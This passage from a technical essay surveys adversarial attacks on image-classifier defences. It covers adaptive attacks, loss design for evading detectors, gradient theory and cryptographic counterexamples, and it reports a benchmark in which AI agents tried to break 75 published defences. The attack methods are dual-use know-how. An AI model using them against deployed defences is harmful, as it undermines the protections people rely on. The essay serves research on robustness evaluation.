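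They also applied the model to diffusion purifiers, where the attacker doesn't know the noise. The reference was the direction PGD finds when given the noise. Attacks with a higher cosine to this reference came closer to matching the accuracy measured with the noise known. But all the attacks without access to the noise had cosines below about 0.2, and the only other point was the reference attack, which has a cosine of 1 by definition.

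To fill the gap, Liu and Wei mixed the reference direction with random ones, as they had for the undefended classifier. The purifier's extra robustness fell smoothly as the cosine with the reference direction rose. But real attacks were more effective than these mixtures at the same cosine. PGD with different noise evidently finds useful changes that the cosine with a single reference direction doesn't capture.

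A low cosine between two attacks is not enough to show that either has failed. In the model, k perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of 1/√k with the direction at the centre of the cap. They all lie within the cap if 1/√k is at least γ/ε, so k can be as large as (ε/γ)². When the budget is four times the distance to the boundary, 16 perpendicular attacks can all succeed, although any two of them have a cosine of 0. An image may also have several separate caps, so two successful attacks may lie in different ones.

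### Attacks that optimise the wrong thing

An accurate gradient helps an attacker only if raising the loss brings the attack closer to success. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* examined 13 defences published at leading machine-learning conferences. Almost all the designers had tried adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and three colleagues reduced every defence's accuracy substantially below the claimed figure. They needed no new techniques, and concluded that the problem lay in how researchers designed their evaluations.

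For seven of the 13 defences, the lessons they list include changing the attack's objective or making sure it was consistent. They call a loss consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack. With an inconsistent loss, an attack can fail even if the optimiser finds the highest possible value.

An attack on a defence that rejects suspicious images succeeds only if two numbers are both positive: w, the wrong class's lead over the correct one, and u, the distance below the detector's alarm threshold. If image A has w = 6 and u = −1, and image B has w = 1 and u = 0.5, an attacker who maximises w + u chooses A, with a total of 5, and the detector catches it. An attacker who maximises the smaller of the two numbers chooses B, which succeeds. Exact gradients of w + u would not have helped the first attacker, because they would only have led to A faster.

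The designers of the local intrinsic dimensionality detector also combined the two goals in a weighted sum when they attacked it, and their attack failed. Athalye and colleagues attributed the failure to the detector's misleading gradient, but the weighted sum could have caused it even if the gradient had been perfect.

Tramèr and colleagues suggest another way to attack detectors, which is to alter an image until its features at an inner layer match those of an ordinary image from a different class. A detector that examines those features then has little to distinguish the altered image from a normal one. This replaces two competing goals, fooling the classifier and evading the detector, with a single one that gradient descent can handle.

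Each of the three attacks works only if an adversarial example exists within the perturbation budget, increasing the loss leads towards that example, and the chosen direction increases the loss over the distances the attacker can use. BPDA, EOT and reparameterisation address only the choice of direction.

### Does a useful defence have to leak?

Intuitively, the three attacks should always find some information to exploit. A defended classifier is useful only if it labels cats and dogs differently. If an image changes gradually from a cat into a dog, the loss for "cat" must rise somewhere on the way. The defence therefore has to let some information through, which an attacker can use.

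Diffusion purifiers provide some support for this, because they mostly preserve changes that turn one natural image into another. A purifier that also removed those changes would destroy differences the classifier needs.

But we can infer little from this argument about how far an image must move before the loss rises. If two CIFAR-10 photographs typically differ by 0.3 per colour value, they are about 16.6 apart in ℓ2 distance. An attacker limited to 8/255 per colour value can move an image at most 1.74, about a tenth of that distance. The loss could stay low within that limit and rise only beyond it. Rounding protected the two-pixel image (0.6, 0.4) in this way while still letting the classifier distinguish the two classes.

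The changes a defence must preserve may also be much weaker than those it removes. Liu and Wei cite estimates that natural images vary in only about 30 independent ways for CIFAR-100 and 45 for ImageNet. If a classifier's gradient were spread evenly over 3,072 directions and a purifier preserved only 30 of them, the gradient would keep about 10% of its length. An attacker could still follow it, but would need to change the image about ten times as much for the same effect.

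A classifier can give stable answers without having stable gradients. A diffusion purifier's output varies widely with its noise, yet the classifier labelled 86% of clean images correctly in Liu and Wei's tests on CIFAR-10. In such cases, the average gradient may be small compared with the gradients for individual noise draws.

A useful classifier's answer must depend on the image, which is a good reason to look for a surrogate. But this dependence doesn't prove that small changes can alter the answer, or that an attacker could find the right ones in a reasonable time. A perfectly robust classifier would also be useful, even though its answer would change only when the image changed enough to turn a cat into something else.

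### How routine the search for a surrogate is

Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because each defence needs its own adjustments. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested whether language models could make those adjustments. They gave AI agents the code of 75 defences and asked them to produce adversarial examples from 1,000 images per defence.

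Fifty-one of the defences came from a search of more than 600,000 preprints for methods with public code that still ran. The other 24 came from a self-study course that had rewritten published defences to make them easy to analyse. A defence counted as broken if an agent reduced accuracy to less than half its level without an attack.

| Agent's model | Simplified defences broken | Real defences broken |
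|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |

The 13% figure is slightly uncertain because the paper gives the count as six out of 51 in one place and nine in another. Either way, the same agent did far better when the code was clean.

The agents worked through four stages. The table shows where they got stuck by giving the number of real defences, out of 51, that passed each stage.

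| Stage | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image and get class probabilities | 15 | 31 |
| Make the calculation differentiable | 12 | 22 |
| Take one useful gradient step | 8 | 13 |
| Build a successful attack with many steps | 6 | 11 |

Half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 40 failures came before it needed a gradient. Many defences processed images in ways that were hard to rewrite for a neural-network library. The agents broke none of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, largely because they kept calling functions that version doesn't have.

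The next two stages are closer to the search for a surrogate, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on nine defences at each. In some cases it couldn't find a replacement for a step that had no derivative. In others it had a nonzero gradient that didn't give a useful direction. One agent wrapped the whole defence in a block and wrote a gradient that just returned the sum of the input pixels. That makes the code run, but there is no reason to expect the resulting gradient to be useful. Carlini and colleagues report that when an iterated attack failed because of obfuscated gradients, the agent never found the right fix.

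People had already broken some of the defences that the agents failed to break. Lee and Kim, for example, broke the diffusion purifier ADP in 2023. On the benchmark's version of ADP, GPT-4o and a reasoning version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet both left accuracy at around 86%, no lower than without an attack. Giving the agents a published attack on a defence didn't help much.

The percentages understate the agents' skill in one way, because the 51 defences include adversarially trained networks. The strongest of these keep well over half of their accuracy under every known attack, so even an expert couldn't break all 51 by the benchmark's definition. Carlini and colleagues also warn that they may have reimplemented some defences poorly. Their copy of DISCO, for example, classifies only 8.9% of images correctly without any attack.

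Newer models did better. In the conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*, published later in 2025, Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the simplified defences and 30% of the real ones. The strongest combination of agents broke 87% and 37%. So by 2025 adaptive attacks could often be automated when the code was clean, but finding a surrogate in a real research codebase was still far from routine.

These figures are now old. The benchmark's public results page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and there appear to be no published results for 2026 models. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents have devised attacks that outperform existing methods against language models. Current agents would probably break more than 37% of the real image defences.

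## Whether a general theorem about gradient leakage is possible

Many defences have leaked a usable direction, but the claim that every efficient defence must leak one is false if certain widely held assumptions in cryptography are true. A general theorem would combine this claim with two others, and the three are often confused. Mathematicians have proved that a gradient takes little computation, provided that the attacker has the program and its steps have suitable derivatives. Theorists have proved that following the gradient finds adversarial examples, but mainly for networks with random weights.

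### The cheap gradient principle

The gradient for a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 entries, so one might expect it to take 3,072 times as much work as the loss itself. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work, notes that this answer seemed almost obvious until the 1980s. In 1983, Walter Baur and Volker Strassen proved that the whole gradient takes only a few times as much work as the function, however many inputs there are. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) gives their theorem for polynomials as

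$$S(\nabla f)\le 5\,S(f)$$

where S is the smallest number of additions and multiplications that suffices.

For example, multiplying 3,072 numbers together takes 3,071 multiplications. Finite differences would repeat this 3,073 times, for a total of about 9.4 million. The backward pass instead reuses the running products, pᵢ = pᵢ₋₁xᵢ. It works back from the final product, tracking v, the derivative of the result with respect to the current running product. At each step it multiplies v by pᵢ₋₁ to get the derivative with respect to xᵢ, and by xᵢ to get the next v. These two extra multiplications per step bring the total to about 9,200.

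The backward pass needs every running product, so the computer has to store thousands of numbers, while the forward pass needs only the latest one. The theorem bounds the number of operations but not the memory, and attackers on diffusion purifiers needed checkpointing to reduce memory use.

A 2008 textbook by Andreas Griewank and Andrea Walther covers smooth functions in general. *On the complexity of nonsmooth automatic differentiation* (Bolte, Boustany and colleagues, 2022) extends the principle to programs containing ReLU and similar functions. Each step must be locally Lipschitz, meaning that near any point its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. If every elementary operation counts as one unit of computation, the program and its gradient together take at most 5 times as much computation as the program alone. A multiplication takes 1 unit on the forward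 pass, and on the backward pass each of its two inputs needs one multiplication and one addition, for a total of 5. The total for ReLU or the exponential is 3.

ReLU has no derivative at exactly zero, so software assigns a value there, usually 0. Bolte and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU program is differentiable at a given point is NP-hard, so no efficient method is likely to exist. Software applies the chain rule without checking for differentiability, and the result is the true gradient at almost every point.

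### Which conditions the defences break

| Obstacle | What the attacker gets cheaply | Condition that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients from rounding | Zero at almost every point | Rounding jumps, so it isn't locally Lipschitz |
| Shattered gradients from defensive distillation | A gradient that the computer stores as zero | The theorem assumes exact arithmetic |
| Stochastic gradients from random resizing | The gradient for one random draw | One run of the program doesn't compute the average loss |
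| Vanishing or exploding gradients from Defense-GAN's loop | The gradient through all 200 steps | None, given exact arithmetic and enough memory |
| A service that returns only scores | Nothing | The attacker doesn't have the program |

The Lipschitz condition lets an attacker add up the slopes along a path to get the total change in the loss. This doesn't work with rounding, because its jumps don't show up in any of the slopes.

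For random resizing, computing the gradient of the exact average loss also takes little compute relative to computing the loss itself, but computing that loss once takes 12,528 predictions.

A defence can meet the conditions and still hinder an attacker. Defense-GAN's loop is one example. Another is a combining rule like CrossMax, whose gradient is exact and takes little compute to calculate but can make PGD oscillate.

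### Why one step fools a random network

Nobody can prove that following gradients leads to adversarial examples in every network, because some networks have no adversarial examples. Theorists have therefore studied typical networks, which they model by drawing the weights independently from a Gaussian distribution.

Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, studied networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before and the sign of the output gives the predicted class. They proved that, for almost all weights, following the gradient for a distance of about ‖x‖/√d flips the sign, where x is the input, d is its dimension, and logarithmic factors are ignored. This works because the output is unlikely to be larger than about √(ln d), and the gradient stays above a fixed length throughout a region wide enough for the attacker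 to cancel the output.

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, showed that one step is enough for much wider networks. Their network has k neurons:

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\sum_{j=1}^{k}a_j\,\psi(w_j\cdot x)$$

Here ψ is the activation function, each aⱼ is +1 or −1 at random, and the entries of wⱼ have variance 1/d, so wⱼ has a length of about 1. The input has length √d, so a typical entry is about 1 in size. The argument compares three sizes:

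- **The output is about 1.** Each wⱼ·x is about 1 in size, and a sum of k such terms with random signs grows like √k, which the factor in front cancels.
- **The gradient's length is about 1.** It is a sum of k vectors of roughly that length, again with random signs and divided by √k.
- **The gradient changes slowly.** Along any fixed direction u, the second derivative contains (wⱼ·u)², which is about 1/d, so the whole sum is about 1/d too. The worst of all possible directions gives about 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors.

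Moving a distance s therefore changes the gradient by at most about s/√d. The attacker must move a distance of about 1 to cancel the output, and the network is almost linear over that distance. The input has length √d, so this step is about 1/√d of its length, or 1.8% when d = 3,072. In the inequality from the previous section, L is about 1/√d, so the guarantee covers steps of up to about 2√d, which for the same d is roughly 111 times the distance the attacker needs.

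This sketch works for smooth activation functions. ReLU needs a separate proof because its gradient jumps whenever a neuron switches on or off. That proof works only for networks with somewhat more neurons than inputs but fewer than exponentially many, and wider networks are still an open problem. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves a similar result for a broader range of activation functions.

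Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri extended the result to any fixed number of layers in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021), again by showing that the network is close to linear around the input. The relative change is still proportional to 1/√d, but the constant grows exponentially with depth. They also proved that the theorem needs some limit on depth. If the number of layers grows as a large enough power of d, a random network can compute an almost constant function, which has no adversarial examples but also can't distinguish between classes.

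The proof for several layers assumes enormous networks. With ℓ hidden layers, the narrowest layer must have at least (Cℓ log d_max)^(240ℓ) neurons, where d_max is the largest width and C is an unspecified constant. Even with one hidden layer and C = 1, a network would need more than 10⁷⁰⁰ inputs. But the effect also appears in much smaller networks. Daniely and Schacham trained networks with 100 neurons per hidden layer to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones, with the images scaled to a length of 28. For most images, gradient descent found an adversarial example within a few units.

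Daniely and Schacham also conjectured a similar result for convolutional networks, which *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) takes up.

### Networks trained on clustered data

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) proved in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* that training can leave a network vulnerable. The weakness of random networks doesn't show this, because they haven't learned anything. The proof covers two-layer ReLU networks of any width, trained by gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The data form k clusters, each with one label, whose centres have length √d and are nearly perpendicular to one another.

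Earlier theorems show that once the training loss is low enough, the direction of the weights approaches a stationary point of the problem of finding the smallest weights that classify every training example with a margin of at least 1. Frei and colleagues proved that the network at every such point classifies new data well, but that changes to the input much shorter than √d can flip its answers. For the same data, there is another two-layer network that an attacker can fool only with changes of length proportional to √d. The vulnerability therefore comes from how the network learned, since the data allow a robust solution.

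The change that fools the network depends only on the data distribution and is the same for every test image. An attacker who knows the data could work out this change without the network's gradient, so hiding the gradient would achieve nothing.

The theorem makes a strong assumption about the data. If the points in a cluster are scattered around its centre μᵢ with standard deviation σ in each coordinate, it requires

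$$k\Big(\max_{i\neq j}|\mu_i\cdot\mu_j|+4\sigma\sqrt d\,\ln d+1\Big)\ \le\ \frac{d-4\sigma\sqrt d\,\ln d+1}{10}$$

With 3,072 inputs and a σ of only 0.018, this allows at most nine clusters, even if their centres are exactly perpendicular. Two clusters with σ = 1 would need about 1.4 million inputs. Photographs of cats vary far too much to form a few tight clusters, so the theorem doesn't apply to CIFAR-10, though training on it might still have the same bias.

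It also covers only undefended networks. Bubeck and colleagues point out that adversarially trained networks resist single gradient steps, and that explaining this theoretically remains a challenge.

### A counterexample built from digital signatures

*Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) gives a counterexample to the claim that every efficient defence leaks. It constructs learning problems in which a classifier has adversarial examples near the original inputs, but no efficient attacker can find them.

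They used digital signatures. The holder of a secret signing key can produce a short signature for a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Forging a signature for a new message would take an impractical amount of computation. The construction can start from any classifier h that small changes fool:

1. Draw an image x, generate a new pair of keys and sign x.
2. Attach the signature and the public key to the image, but not the signing key.
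3. Store the public key in an error-correcting code, which spreads it over so many bits that replacing it would exceed the attacker's budget.
4. At test time, check the signature. If it is valid, return h(x), and otherwise reject the input.

The budget here limits how many bits the attacker can change. An attacker who alters x needs a new signature, and signing with their own key would require changing more bits than the budget allows. With unlimited time, the attacker could try every possible signature. For 256-bit signatures, this takes up to 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) attempts, but the successful signature changes at most 256 bits beyond the changes to x. A nearby adversarial example therefore exists, but it is practically impossible to find.

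Garg and colleagues proved that an efficient attacker's success rate is barely higher than h's error rate on unaltered images, even when the attacker's budget is a constant fraction of the attached key's length. An unlimited attacker with a budget only a few bits larger succeeds at least as often as against h alone. The proof assumes that some functions are easy to compute but take exponential time to reverse, as cryptographers generally believe. White-box access doesn't help the attacker because nothing in the classifier is secret.

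The gradient of h still leaks, so an attacker can follow it to an image x′ that h misclassifies. BPDA can skip the signature check on the backward pass. But the defence still runs that check on the forward pass and rejects x′, so knowing how to fool the classifier in a defence isn't always enough to break the defence.

Requiring an ordinary neural network doesn't rule this out, because a ReLU network can carry out any digital calculation, including a signature check. For inputs of 0 or 1, max(a + b − 1, 0) computes AND and 1 − a computes NOT, and combining these gives every other logical operation. Such a network meets all the conditions of the cheap gradient principle, but its gradient still doesn't lead an efficient attacker to an adversarial example. The theorems about random networks don't contradict this, because random weights would practically never produce a signature check.

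The classifier doesn't need the option to reject inputs either. Garg and colleagues built another problem with two labels where the classifier must always answer. Efficient attackers almost never fool it, but attackers with unlimited computation can make its answers no better than a coin toss. Related work includes classifiers whose weaknesses no efficient search can find.

### Why photographs are different

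A signature protects an input because almost every string of bits is an invalid signature and only the key's holder can produce a valid one. Photographs have no equivalent, since retaking a picture of the same scene with slightly different light or sensor noise gives another valid photograph. An image classifier therefore has to accept an enormous number of neighbours of every image. Cameras could sign their files, but the classifier would then reject any resized or compressed copy, and it would be checking the file's origin without recognising images more robustly. Garg and colleagues leave open whether computational hardness could protect image classifiers.

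They also proved a result in the opposite direction. If the data are easy to sample and a classifier resists efficient attackers better than unlimited ones, then one can generate logical puzzles that almost always have a solution but that no efficient method can solve. Without such puzzles, efficient attackers would do practically as well as unlimited ones. Whether every efficient defence leaks therefore depends on whether this kind of hardness exists, and an unrestricted proof that they all leak would also refute an assumption behind much of modern cryptography.

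A positive theorem is possible if the data are simple enough. Garg and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Mahloujifar and Mahmoody for inputs whose entries are all statistically independent. For such inputs, an efficient attacker can find adversarial examples by changing a share of the entries that shrinks towards zero as the inputs get larger. The result doesn't apply to photographs, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours.

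### Watermarks, transferable attacks and defences

Recent theory asks which tasks allow a defence at all. Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, proved that every classification task that a learner can solve with a given amount of computation allows at least one of the following:

- **A watermark.** The owner of a model can produce questions that look natural but that someone who copies the model will get wrong, which proves where the copy came from.
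- **An adversarial defence.** A defender can publish an accurate model and detect any set of questions on which it makes many mistakes.
- **A transferable attack.** An attacker can produce natural-looking questions that fool every defender with comparable resources.

The proof sets up a game between a player who makes watermarks and one who tries to remove them. Each player chooses from a huge but finite number of programs, so the game has an equilibrium. If the remover does well at equilibrium, its strategy works against every watermark, and the defender can use that strategy to detect attacks by checking how often the strategy's answers differ from the published model's. If the remover does badly, a watermark or a transferable attack exists.

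In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) dropped the watermark. In their version, every learnable classification task allows either a transferable attack or a defence, provided the successful side has roughly the square of its opponents' computing resources. This looks close to a general theorem about leakage, but the guarantees are weak. With one choice of constants, a defence counts as successful if every attacker either causes mistakes on at most 25% of the questions or changes the alarm rate by at least 0.005 percentage points.

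The squared resources are an even bigger limitation. Suppose classifying one image takes 10⁹ operations and training takes 1.5 × 10¹⁶. The square root of the training cost is about 1.2 × 10⁸, so a defence of that size would have a guarantee only against attackers who can't afford to run the classifier once. Against 1,000 PGD steps, the defender would need about 10²⁵ operations. (This is only a rough guide, because the theorem counts logic gates and ignores constant factors.)

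Neither theorem has a perturbation budget, and the attacker may send any questions that look natural as a group, even if none of them is close to a particular original. The attack can be any program of limited size, so the theorems don't show that an attacker could find it using gradients. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss prove that a defender who computes more after seeing the input, as a purifier does, can be strictly stronger, but only for tasks in which a question can have many valid answers.

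Głuch and colleagues also proved that a defence exists against all attackers, even ones with unlimited computing power, when the correct labelling comes from a simple enough family of rules. They measure simplicity by VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. A task with a transferable attack, by contrast, must contain two kinds of data that differ substantially but that no efficient test can tell apart. It isn't known whether image classification belongs to either group.

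### What a true theorem would have to assume

A theorem that avoids these counterexamples might take this form. Suppose that a classifier from a certain family is accurate enough on a certain kind of data, and that a share p of its inputs have adversarial examples within distance ε. Then an attacker with a stated amount of computation can find adversarial examples within distance cε for nearly the same share of inputs, where c is a modest constant.

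| Assumption about | What the theorem would have to require | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Natural inputs have many natural neighbours and carry no mark that is hard to forge | Signed inputs protect a fragile classifier |
| Architecture and training | The weights come from a specified training method, or the loss varies smoothly enough at the scale of ε | A ReLU network can check signatures |
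| Attacker's cost | A limit on gradient computations or queries, and a statement of which random values the attacker knows | An unlimited search finds every adversarial example, so the theorem would say nothing about leakage |
| Accuracy | The classifier is much better than chance and rejects few natural inputs | A constant classifier has nothing to leak |
| Vulnerability | Adversarial examples exist for a stated share of inputs | A certified classifier has none within its certified distance |

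A theorem that allows the attacker a larger budget, cε, still needs an assumption about data. In the signature construction, an attacker with unlimited computation needs only slightly more changes than against h. An efficient attacker fails even with a budget that grows in proportion to the attached key's length, so no fixed c is large enough for it to succeed.

The assumption about architecture is probably the hardest to get right. If it requires the network to be nearly linear over a distance of ε, the theorem follows almost at once from the argument for random networks, but doesn't cover the defences in question, many of which make the loss flat, jagged or discontinuous. Requiring the loss to be smooth only after averaging over noise would cover rounding and random resizing. A proof would then have to show that the averaged loss has a large enough gradient, that its slope continues far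 enough, and that an image with a high averaged loss fools the real classifier.

Accuracy doesn't guarantee any of this, since an accurate classifier's loss may start to rise only at distances well beyond ε. A proof would need facts about natural images and how training uses them. Frei and colleagues have such a proof for two-layer networks and data in well-separated clusters. Extending it to deep networks, realistic images and a preprocessing step chosen by the defender would be more promising than trying to prove the claim for every efficient program.
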